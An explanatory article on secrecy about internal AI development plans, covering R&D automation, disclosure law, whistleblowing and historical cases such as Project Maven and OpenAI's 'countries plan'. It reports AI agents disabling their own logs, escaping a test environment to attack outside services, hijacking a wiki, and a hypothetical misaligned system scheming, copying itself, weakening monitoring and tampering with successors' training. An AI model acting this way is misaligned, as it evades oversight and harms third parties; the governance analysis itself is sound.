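# Transparency and whistleblowing about undisclosed AI development plans inside companies

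## What is an undisclosed AI development plan?

An undisclosed AI development plan is an intention or decision about building or using an AI system that a company's leaders have not shared with the people who oversee the company or the people the plan will affect. Such plans are mostly a concern at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law defines this group differently. Plans to hand AI research over to AI systems attract the most concern.

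### Plans, capabilities, deployments and incidents

A hypothetical frontier developer, Larkfield, illustrates how a plan differs from a capability, an internal deployment and an incident. In March, its chief executive and head of research decide that by December AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) will choose and launch most of the company's training experiments, without a person approving each one. That decision is a plan. In April, Larkfield's newest model finishes a test task that would take an engineer two days. That is a capability, something the system can do whether or not anyone uses it. In May, forty engineers start writing training code with the model, which customers can't buy yet. This is an internal deployment. In June, one of the agents switches off the log that records its own commands, which is an incident.

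A plan leaves less evidence than the other three. The test produced a score, the deployment has user accounts, and somebody will notice the gap in the log. A plan may exist only in a conversation between two people, and it can be hard to tell when talk has become a decision. Spending and permissions are probably the best signs of one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how they divide their computing power, how many human researchers they employ and what their AI systems have permission to do. At Larkfield, those measures would start to change well before December.

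Internal deployment is best understood as use of a system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the company but are also available to the public. They instead count any model that does certain jobs there, such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure. Their objection seems right, because Larkfield could put its model on sale in September without changing its December plan.

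### Letting AI do AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that produces new AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide it into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to pursue. They design experiments, which means writing code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that have to be monitored for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do any of this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage.

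Recursive self-improvement might follow, with AI systems building better successors, which then build better ones. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces the idea to a computing pioneer's 1966 prediction of an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the steps towards it as the company's staff have experienced them. Until 2023 people wrote the code. Then chatbots supplied snippets for them to paste in, then agents wrote and edited whole files, and now agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. In the last step, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and does not date, models would build and train their successors.

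No company says it has fully automated AI R&D, but AI already does part of the work. Anthropic's models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's measurement that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

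Would the loop speed up or fizzle out? Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a growing artificial workforce has to outrun that effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues express the balance as a number, r, the returns to research effort once automation is complete:

- If r is below 1, diminishing returns win and progress fades.
- If r equals 1, progress continues at the same rate.
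- If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

The cited central estimates for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the data are thin, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

A company can do all of this without releasing a product. A better chip takes years to manufacture, but a company with a better model can have its researchers use it almost at once to build the next one. Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a developer might prefer to keep its best systems internal: they could do the work of its scarcest and most expensive employees, and rivals could not learn from a system they never saw. This was a forecast, made in April 2025 on modest evidence, such as the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 in house before releasing it. But if each generation helps to build the next within months,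 a delay of that kind is long enough for a company to carry out much of a plan like Larkfield's between public releases, and anyone who followed only its products would miss it.

### Hidden from whom?

Whether a plan is undisclosed depends on the audience. Six audiences matter, and at Larkfield in the summer, each knows a different part of the plan.

| Audience | Its stake in the plan | What it knows at Larkfield |
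|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Oversees the chief executive and can dismiss them | That "automation" will speed up research; nothing about dropping human approval |
| Staff | Do the work, and may see the dangers first | Forty engineers know everything; the rest know nothing |
| Shareholders | Own the company and bear its losses | That spending on computing will rise |
| Regulators | Enforce the law | The contents of a confidential risk summary, which predates the plan |
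| Third-party evaluators | Examine the company's models, records or safety practices from outside, with its consent | How the model scored in April; nothing about its next job |
| The public | Lives with the results | That the company is "exploring" AI research assistants |

The row for the board covers the possibility that executives could keep a plan from it. Stix and colleagues list the groups to which a company might restrict a new system, from the whole staff to selected teams to the leadership. The narrowest groups are the chief executive and senior executives without the board, or the chief executive alone. The list concerns who could use a system, and Stix and colleagues had no public information on what companies actually do. But a group small enough to keep a system to itself could presumably keep a plan to itself too.

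Under existing arrangements, some audiences already learn things that others do not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. (Catastrophic risk refers to the very large harms that state frontier laws cover, and each statute defines it.) The summaries are confidential, and the California Legislature exempted them from the public records law, so officials may know things that voters cannot find out. Employees can know about risks before either group does. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) reports that at least 24 sources spoke to the news outlet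 Axios about the dangers of models still in development.

A company can also announce a plan publicly but withhold the details of how it will work. In a 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). The goal and date don't reveal which decisions the company will let such a researcher make without approval.

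Some of this layering is deliberate and sensible. Charnock and colleagues want the public to get high-level or redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders get the sensitive detail. Chan, Padarath and colleagues likewise think that protecting commercial secrets or personal privacy could justify showing some measurements only to auditors or key government officials.

### Confidentiality, silence and falsehood

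Whether a company was wrong to keep a plan secret depends on what it was obliged to disclose and to whom, and on what it said.

Most secrecy is ordinary confidentiality, where no law or contract requires the company to disclose its plans and it has commercial reasons not to. Federal law supports this secrecy by listing "plans" among the kinds of information that can be a trade secret (U.S. Code, *Definitions*, 2021). The company's reasons are often good. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up their own automation. If Larkfield tells the public nothing about December and no rule required it to, there is nothing to punish. People who think the public should know have to persuade the company or get a legislature to create a duty to disclose.

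Silence is different when a company has a duty to speak. Suppose a statute required Larkfield to report plans to remove human approval from its research, and Larkfield reported nothing. The remedy is to enforce the existing rule, but it is not obvious who may do so. Investors ran into this problem in the US Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content near 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap for shipping fuel, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced a drop in storage contracts, and its shares fell 41%. A shareholder sued under Rule 10b-5(b), a federal rule against misleading people who trade in securities, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends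 like this one.

The justices ruled unanimously for Macquarie. Rule 10b-5(b) covers lies and half-truths, which are true statements that leave out a critical qualification, but it does not cover pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still act against a company that broke the disclosure regulation, but a private investor suing under this rule has to identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. Congress can make omitting a required fact enough for liability, and it has done so for the registration statements that companies file before selling new securities.

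False statements are the third kind of secrecy. If Larkfield tells reporters in July that it has no intention of letting agents launch experiments unsupervised, it has lied. If it says "our people approve every experiment today" when asked about its plans for the winter, it has told a half-truth. To remedy the deception, the company should have to correct the record, and people who relied on the statement may deserve compensation. It may not matter that Larkfield had no duty to say anything, because once it chose to speak, it had to avoid misleading people. Deception is hard to prove because someone has to show what the company said, what was true and often what the speaker knew. Lawmakers also worry about punishing honest mistakes. A California State Assembly committee recorded that amendments to SB 53 added an exception to its ban on false or misleading statements for those made in good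 faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

A single remedy would not work well for all these cases. Heavier fines for lying would do nothing about a plan that no one was required to disclose, and a new reporting duty achieves little if no one has the power or the will to enforce it.

### Four ways a plan becomes known

The company can disclose its own plan. OpenAI published its account of its research intern this way, and Anthropic published figures on its own code. The weakness is that leaders choose what to include and when to publish. OpenAI argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

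Legally required reports remove some of that choice. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. The summaries of internal risk go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report any event involving a frontier model that meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Larkfield's tampered log might qualify, but its decision in March would not, because nothing had happened yet.

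As an example of outside inspection, Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing auditors inside some AI companies, and compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To learn how a company intends to use a model, an inspector needs access to the company's documents and people, because access to the model alone shows only what it can do.

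The remaining route is whistleblowing. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a director or a regulator. A Larkfield engineer who sells the December plan to a competitor is not a whistleblower. Whistleblowers usually fear retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for making the report. Retaliation is unlawful only when the report is a protected disclosure, which means that its subject, the person making it and the recipient all meet the law's conditions. California's legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 while amending the bill, so if a Larkfield employee and a contractor sent the same warning to the same office, that statute could protect the employee but not the contractor.

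Two kinds of contract can also keep insiders quiet. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, and almost any company with trade secrets uses one. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. If a former Larkfield engineer told a newspaper that the company's published safety framework is too weak, that could breach a non-disparagement agreement but would not breach a non-disclosure agreement, because the framework is public.

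## Why does secrecy about internal AI plans matter for governance?

Most oversight of AI begins when a company releases a model, but some of the worst risks could arise earlier, from how the company uses the model internally. Boards, governments and the public can't respond to a plan they don't know about, and a company whose AI systems do much of its research might carry out a plan within months. But companies have good reasons to keep plans secret, and a few of those are reasons to keep them secret even from regulators.

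### Why the best systems may stay inside

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues warned that companies have incentives to keep their best AI systems internal. A company that could use its models to expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more than it would by selling access to those models. Hiding its best systems from rivals would matter most if the first company to build human-level AI won most of the market. The start-up Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system, so it may never release its earlier systems.

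Events since then fit this argument only partly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, notes that companies now acknowledge that their internal agents are the real frontier of AI capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at a time. But companies still discuss this work publicly, although Stix and colleagues thought they might go quiet. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of its progress in September, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules.

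Outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the information that companies release about AI R&D automation as patchy and voluntary.

### Oversight that starts at release

Many safety policies rely on testing a model before the public gets it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why that is too late for some risks. Testing before release works well for cars, toys and medical devices, because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in some cases even during training. A thief could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging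 research or copying itself to outside computers.

Theft is especially hard to guard against by testing. A company can stop selling a model or using it internally, but someone can still steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, produced by training) while the company holds them. METR still wants companies to test models before release, but it also wants them to check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and publish how they will decide whether to build a more powerful model.

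Stix and colleagues add that internal systems might have weaker safeguards than public ones. Researchers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. A company's reputation depends on how its products treat customers, so it has less incentive to restrict what staff use. Agents doing research may also need permission to edit training code or start experiments, which customers' chatbots don't have. In 2025 this was informed guesswork, because companies had published almost nothing about their internal safeguards.

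There is now better evidence that unreleased models can cause harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recounts how several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment in July 2026. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test scheduled for the models' launch would have come too late to prevent this.

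Regulators in other industries sometimes step in before a product goes on sale. According to Stix and colleagues, a US manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency that a new chemical won't pose an unreasonable risk before trying it in a test market. The manufacturer must then not exceed the quantity, or the number of people exposed, that it reported to the agency. Larkfield's December plan would face no equivalent check if oversight began only with the company's next product.

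### Losing control of the research

Stix and colleagues first describe the danger of people losing control of AI research to a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Such a system might scheme, that is, pursue its goals covertly while appearing to cooperate.

In one hypothetical scenario, a company gives an AI system the broad mission of improving AI research. It does well at first, perhaps cutting training costs to a third, so the developers give it harder projects and more computing power. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its objective slow it down. The system could conclude that it would achieve more with extra resources and fewer interruptions. If it quietly works around a rule and gets better results, training rewards the workaround and makes similar behavior more likely. It might eventually make hidden copies of itself or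 weaken the company's monitoring, while the developers see mostly its successes.

An AI system that helps build its successor could do more damage by tampering with the training data or safety tests, so that the next model shares its goals and is more capable of pursuing them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

Stix and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how fast such a process could move. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If AI researchers raise the yearly gain to nine times, the company matches a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^(1/2) = 3. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. At triple speed, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

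A doubling in the pace of AI progress no longer looks far-fetched. Pistillo and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although that estimate concerns capabilities rather than efficiency. If progress were twice as fast, each risk summary that large developers send to California every three months would cover what used to be six months of progress.

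How much to worry depends on whether such systems would scheme and whether their developers would notice. When Stix and colleagues wrote, the evidence was mainly of models scheming incompetently in controlled tests. Such tests have since become less reassuring, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned.

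Disclosing a plan would give outsiders a chance to ask for better checks before the company delegates more work to AI agents, and would help governments prepare. An emergency plan might fail if officials assumed that people were still running experiments that agents had already taken over. Disclosure would not make the system aligned, however, and a completely open company could still lose control of its research.

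### Power in a few hands

A perfectly obedient system could also be dangerous if it obeys only a few people. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. If the improvements came from better software, the company would need little new hardware, so people who track chip purchases and data centre construction might see nothing unusual. Regulators could be too slow to respond, and workers would have less leverage because the company would barely need them.

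Stix and colleagues, drawing on 2025 work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, describe a worst case in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a government. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, but AI systems could do much of their work. The group might build systems with hidden loyalties, hack automated military equipment, develop weapons in secret or disrupt the state's response before resistance could organise. Hidden loyalties in particular depend on secrecy, since a government that knew about them would presumably refuse to use the system.

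This is the more speculative of the two dangers. It requires AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as persuasion and cyber operations, and some routes also require armed forces that rely heavily on AI. A rival company with similar systems would make a takeover harder. IFP also calls the risk speculative but takes it seriously, because automation could widen the gap between a company's internal models and those available to everyone else. The public can judge the size of that gap only if companies disclose something about their internal models.

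### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

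Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that automation would amplify other risks. In 17, participants worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Only six transcripts raised the concentration of power.

The findings on secrecy are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. According to the results section, 20 people clearly addressed whether companies would release systems capable of AI research, of whom ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the figure in the results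 section is more cautious.

In twelve transcripts, participants mentioned protecting a competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep AI models internal. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But participants in ten transcripts also mentioned financial pressure to release models. A start-up founder argued that companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and do so by showing investors growing revenue. One PhD student predicted that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the strongest for themselves, which could bring in revenue while preserving their advantage.

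Interviews like these can't show how common a view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Many participants had written about the subject or knew someone connected with the project, so they were probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues. One author developed the interview categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' answers for the charts.

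The interviews also cannot show what companies will do. Most participants did not run a frontier company, and anyone who knew of a confidential plan had good reason not to mention it. Researchers at frontier companies generally saw a clearer path to automation than academics did. They may have seen stronger evidence, or the companies may attract people who already believe in it, and 25 conversations are not enough to determine which.

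### Fewer people who could object

Companies find it hard to hide a large project from the people who build it. Engineers have to write the code and managers have to find the money, and any of them might object, resign or warn someone outside. If AI agents do most of the work, leaders can tell fewer people about the project. At Larkfield, forty engineers know about the December plan, but a later plan might need only four once agents can launch experiments by themselves.

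Automation could also reduce the bargaining power of employees who know about undisclosed plans, because a threat to resign means less when AI agents can do the job. Six of the transcripts Field and colleagues collected included worries about human researchers becoming irrelevant or losing their jobs. Stix and colleagues note that AI systems have no comparable bargaining power, and that developers could train them not to strike.

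The circle of insiders is still large, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, and describes people as still important to the work. Many insiders are evidently willing to speak up. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 frontier company employees signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. But the companies had already announced their general aim of automating research, and it is unclear from the letter how many signatories knew about any particular plan.

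A better test is which jobs people still do. Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the important decisions. Agents now do much of the work and a growing share of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, or roughly one or two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million records. People review about 50 of these after the automated filtering, so at most about one in a million gets a human safety review. An engineer who gives an agent a task will still usually look at the result, but may know little about how the task fits into a larger plan.

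People still set the overall direction of research, and senior staff approve the most consequential steps. These decision-makers are also the people most likely to have made the undisclosed plan. If AI agents replace junior researchers before they replace executives, a company could lose many of its potential whistleblowers while its leaders keep all their authority. No published figures show that this has happened. Agents do leave records that an inspector could read later, but the company controls those records, and the inspector would need a reason to ask for them.

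### The case for keeping plans secret

Companies' strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. A foreign intelligence service or a rival could learn from a detailed research plan what is worth stealing and where to find it. IFP expects companies' models and research advances to become more valuable to such thieves as automation progresses. Even METR, which wants more openness, accepts that hiding a model's existence or capabilities provides some security.

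The risk of theft justifies withholding technical details from the public. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator, but it still matters because every office that holds a copy of the plan is another place it could be stolen from. The company could reduce that risk by leaving out details the regulator doesn't need, or by letting officials with security clearance read the plan at the company's offices. Stix and colleagues recommend sharing critical safety information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

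Charnock and colleagues warned that publishing a plan could also make competitors speed up. A rival that learned of Larkfield's December deadline might aim for October and spend less time on safety. Stix and colleagues suggest that withholding information about the best systems could slow the race. But secrecy could also speed it up if rivals overestimate Larkfield's progress. IFP thinks commercial and geopolitical concerns are manageable, partly because most leading companies in the US and China probably already understand the general technical measurements. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. Fear of a race can be a reasonable ground for keeping such information from the public, but competitors couldn't react to a confidential report to a regulator unless it leaked.

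Plans also change, sometimes weekly. If Larkfield had to report every intention, officials would receive many ideas its researchers had already abandoned. Publishing early drafts might also make leaders reluctant to drop a bad idea, or expose them to accusations of dishonesty when they did. These are good reasons not to report drafts, even to a regulator. But they don't justify hiding a decision once the company acts on it, for example by letting agents start experiments without approval. Larkfield then has something definite to report, and it can report again if it changes its mind.

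The need for candid debate is perhaps the hardest objection for regulators to answer. A company is safer if its employees can tell the chief executive that a plan is reckless. A researcher at one frontier company told Field and colleagues that leaders there talked openly about the risks of automated research and encouraged staff to think about them. If every such conversation could end up in a newspaper or an enforcement action, people might stop writing their doubts down. Regulators may pose a greater threat than the public because they can impose penalties.

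But a company can keep its internal debate private and still disclose what it decided. Larkfield could tell a regulator that it will remove human approval in December, and explain which safeguards will replace it, without naming the employees who objected. After a serious accident, investigators would have a stronger claim to see the arguments as well.

Disclosing AI plans only to a regulator works if the regulator can understand the information and act on it. IFP argues that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with progress towards full automation, and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI. It also wants companies to voluntarily publish more about their automation, but would limit legally required public disclosure to information about managing risk. If officials can't yet make good use of confidential reports, companies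 have a weaker case for withholding everything from independent experts and the public.

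## Which plans and facts have AI companies withheld, and how did they come out?

The best-documented cases of secrecy at AI companies involve a Pentagon contract, a censored search engine, a scheme to raise money from rival governments and a website that AI agents took over. None of them involves a plan to hand research over to AI systems. Google employees exposed the first two in 2018. Reporters and outside researchers revealed the others, and a lawsuit has made some private emails and notes public. In several of these cases, people still disagree about what the company intended.

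### Project Maven and Dragonfly

In September 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google was a subcontractor and did not announce the deal. In emails that The New York Times later obtained, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, suggested presenting the deal as ordinary cloud computing and avoiding "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". The emails are rare direct evidence of a senior person wanting to keep a particular fact from the public, as opposed to a company merely failing to announce it.

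Many Google employees learned of the contract about six months later through an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo broke the story in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but emails later published by The Intercept mentioned $15 million at first, possibly rising to $250 million a year. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

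Dragonfly was a Google search engine for China that would have blocked results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Work began in spring 2017, and Google told only a few hundred of its roughly 88,000 employees. People who had worked on the project later told The Intercept that executives kept members of Google's security and privacy teams out of key meetings. The project stayed secret until The Intercept published leaked documents in August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work.

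Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Dragonfly as exploratory, but a leaked transcript showed that the head of search, Ben Gomes, had told the team in July 2018 that the company was aiming to launch in six to nine months. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. The Intercept attributed its collapse largely to objections from Google's privacy staff, who were responsible for raising such concerns but had learned from news reports based on leaks that the team was using search data from a Chinese website.

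Both secrets depended on many people staying quiet, and some of those people thought the work was wrong. A plan known only to a few willing executives would be much less likely to come out this way.

### OpenAI's "countries plan"

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from governments in return for access to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Employees called this the "countries plan". OpenAI was then a nonprofit with about 60 employees, and its main funder, Elon Musk, was leaving. Detailed accounts of the plan appeared in 2026, in The Wall Street Journal in March, The New Yorker in April and The Atlantic in September.

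In all three accounts, OpenAI's leaders talked about taking money from several governments, including rivals of the United States, and some colleagues were appalled. The accounts differ on how far the discussions went.

The Journal's version, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, is the mildest. An ethics adviser gave a presentation on how OpenAI might coordinate AI companies and help bring about an international regime for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, saw this as a way to raise money. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, asked which governments would be buying. Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting. According to the Journal, however, OpenAI only "briefly batted around" the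 idea.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, New Yorker reporters who reviewed documents from the time found that Brockman proposed playing world powers against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war, and that the plan was popular with executives. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, because any country that refused to pay would have to worry about the ones that did. The New Yorker also reported that executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, which would take it beyond an internal brainstorm.

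The Atlantic's article is by Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), OpenAI's leaders first imagined a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks. Five people told Roose that the plan became a contest in which the United States, China and Russia would pay for priority access. Another Chinese summary, Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, describes the reasoning of Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They expected governments to take AGI out of private hands eventually, so they thought OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. In December 2017, Amodei warned them by email that the plan would worsen an arms race, could contribute to human rights atrocities and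 would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

OpenAI disputes all this. It told The New Yorker that the magazine's description was "ridiculous" and that people had only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. It told The Atlantic that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. A government that pays for early access has not necessarily bought AGI, so its statement to The Atlantic and the five sources' account could both be literally true.

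Accounts differ on why OpenAI dropped the plan. According to The New Yorker, it did so after several employees talked about quitting. In Long's summary of The Atlantic, leaders shelved the plan when Microsoft came in as a funder. Microsoft did not invest until 2019, so in that account the plan lasted until OpenAI found a better source of money, whereas in The New Yorker's the staff stopped it quickly.

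Some of the witnesses have an interest in making OpenAI look bad. Amodei and Clark left to found Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and To Vima reports that Anthropic's internal strategy is to present itself as the "healthy alternative". That's a reason to give more weight to the documents than to the recollections. According to Long, the departing group and OpenAI also agreed not to disparage each other, which may partly explain why the story took so long to come out.

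The evidence indicates that OpenAI's leaders discussed this idea and then dropped it. Employees heard about it at a company meeting. OpenAI didn't tell the public or the governments concerned, but no one has identified a rule that required it to. The main dispute is over how close the company came to adopting the idea.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's magazine, Fortune, covered the hijacking on 7 September 2026.

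The agents left traces on a website that OpenAI didn't control, where other people could find them, but a decision like Larkfield's would leave traces on the company's own computers.

OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such events. In the week before Nolan's article of 5 October, it announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", including a second case in which its agents targeted the Australian government. That week, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both investigations cover more than the wiki, so they can't be attributed to that one delay alone. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information, but it was unclear whether the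 information related to these incidents.

Delay can be justified, since engineers may need time to work out what the agents did, and publishing details of an unfixed security weakness could help attackers. These reasons become less convincing as the months pass, especially as grounds for not telling the affected site's owner. Showing deliberate concealment would require evidence of when OpenAI's managers understood what had happened and what they then decided. The public evidence points to a serious failure to disclose, but it doesn't show whether managers chose to stay silent or never made a decision.

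### What a lawsuit can bring out

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it could refuse to give a reporter. During discovery, each side can require the other to produce relevant records and can question its witnesses under oath. Much of this stays confidential, but some becomes public when lawyers file it with the court or a judge quotes it.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The company responded by publishing some of its early emails. In one from January 2016, to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought that everyone should benefit from the technology but that OpenAI did not have to share the science, although sharing everything was the best strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term.

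This email comes closer than the countries plan to being an undisclosed plan about openness itself. OpenAI had publicly promised a month earlier to share its research widely, while two of its founders privately expected to share less. The public could not read the email for eight years. But the promise allowed some exceptions, and two people agreeing about the future in an email is weak evidence of a company decision. OpenAI also published the email in its own defence, to show that Musk had accepted the change he was now complaining about.

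Discovery in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later produced Brockman's private notes. In autumn 2017, while the other founders were arguing with Musk over whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman wrote that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if they became a for-profit corporation three months later. The judge quoted the notes in her January 2026 ruling that Musk's claims should go to trial. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers took the notes out of context, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control. OpenAI did not create a for-profit arm until 2019. The notes are good evidence that Brockman worried about misleading Musk, but much weaker evidence that he and his colleagues had already settled on a plan and hidden it.

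Litigation is a slow and haphazard way to learn about current plans. Somebody with a legal claim has to sue, the records have to be relevant to the claim, and the parties then choose which passages to show the court. Musk's case also produced testimony about OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, but only two years after the crisis.

### Allegations and loose talk

Other claims rest mainly on one person's suspicions. While OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately, Amodei asked Sam Altman for a list of approved customers. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. He also wanted the Microsoft deal to preserve a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. According to Long, Amodei believed that Altman had either conceded the point to secure the deal or never raised it, and then lied about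 it. If so, Altman was deceiving a senior colleague, not just keeping information confidential. But the two lists could have an innocent explanation, and Amodei's belief doesn't establish what Altman said to Microsoft.

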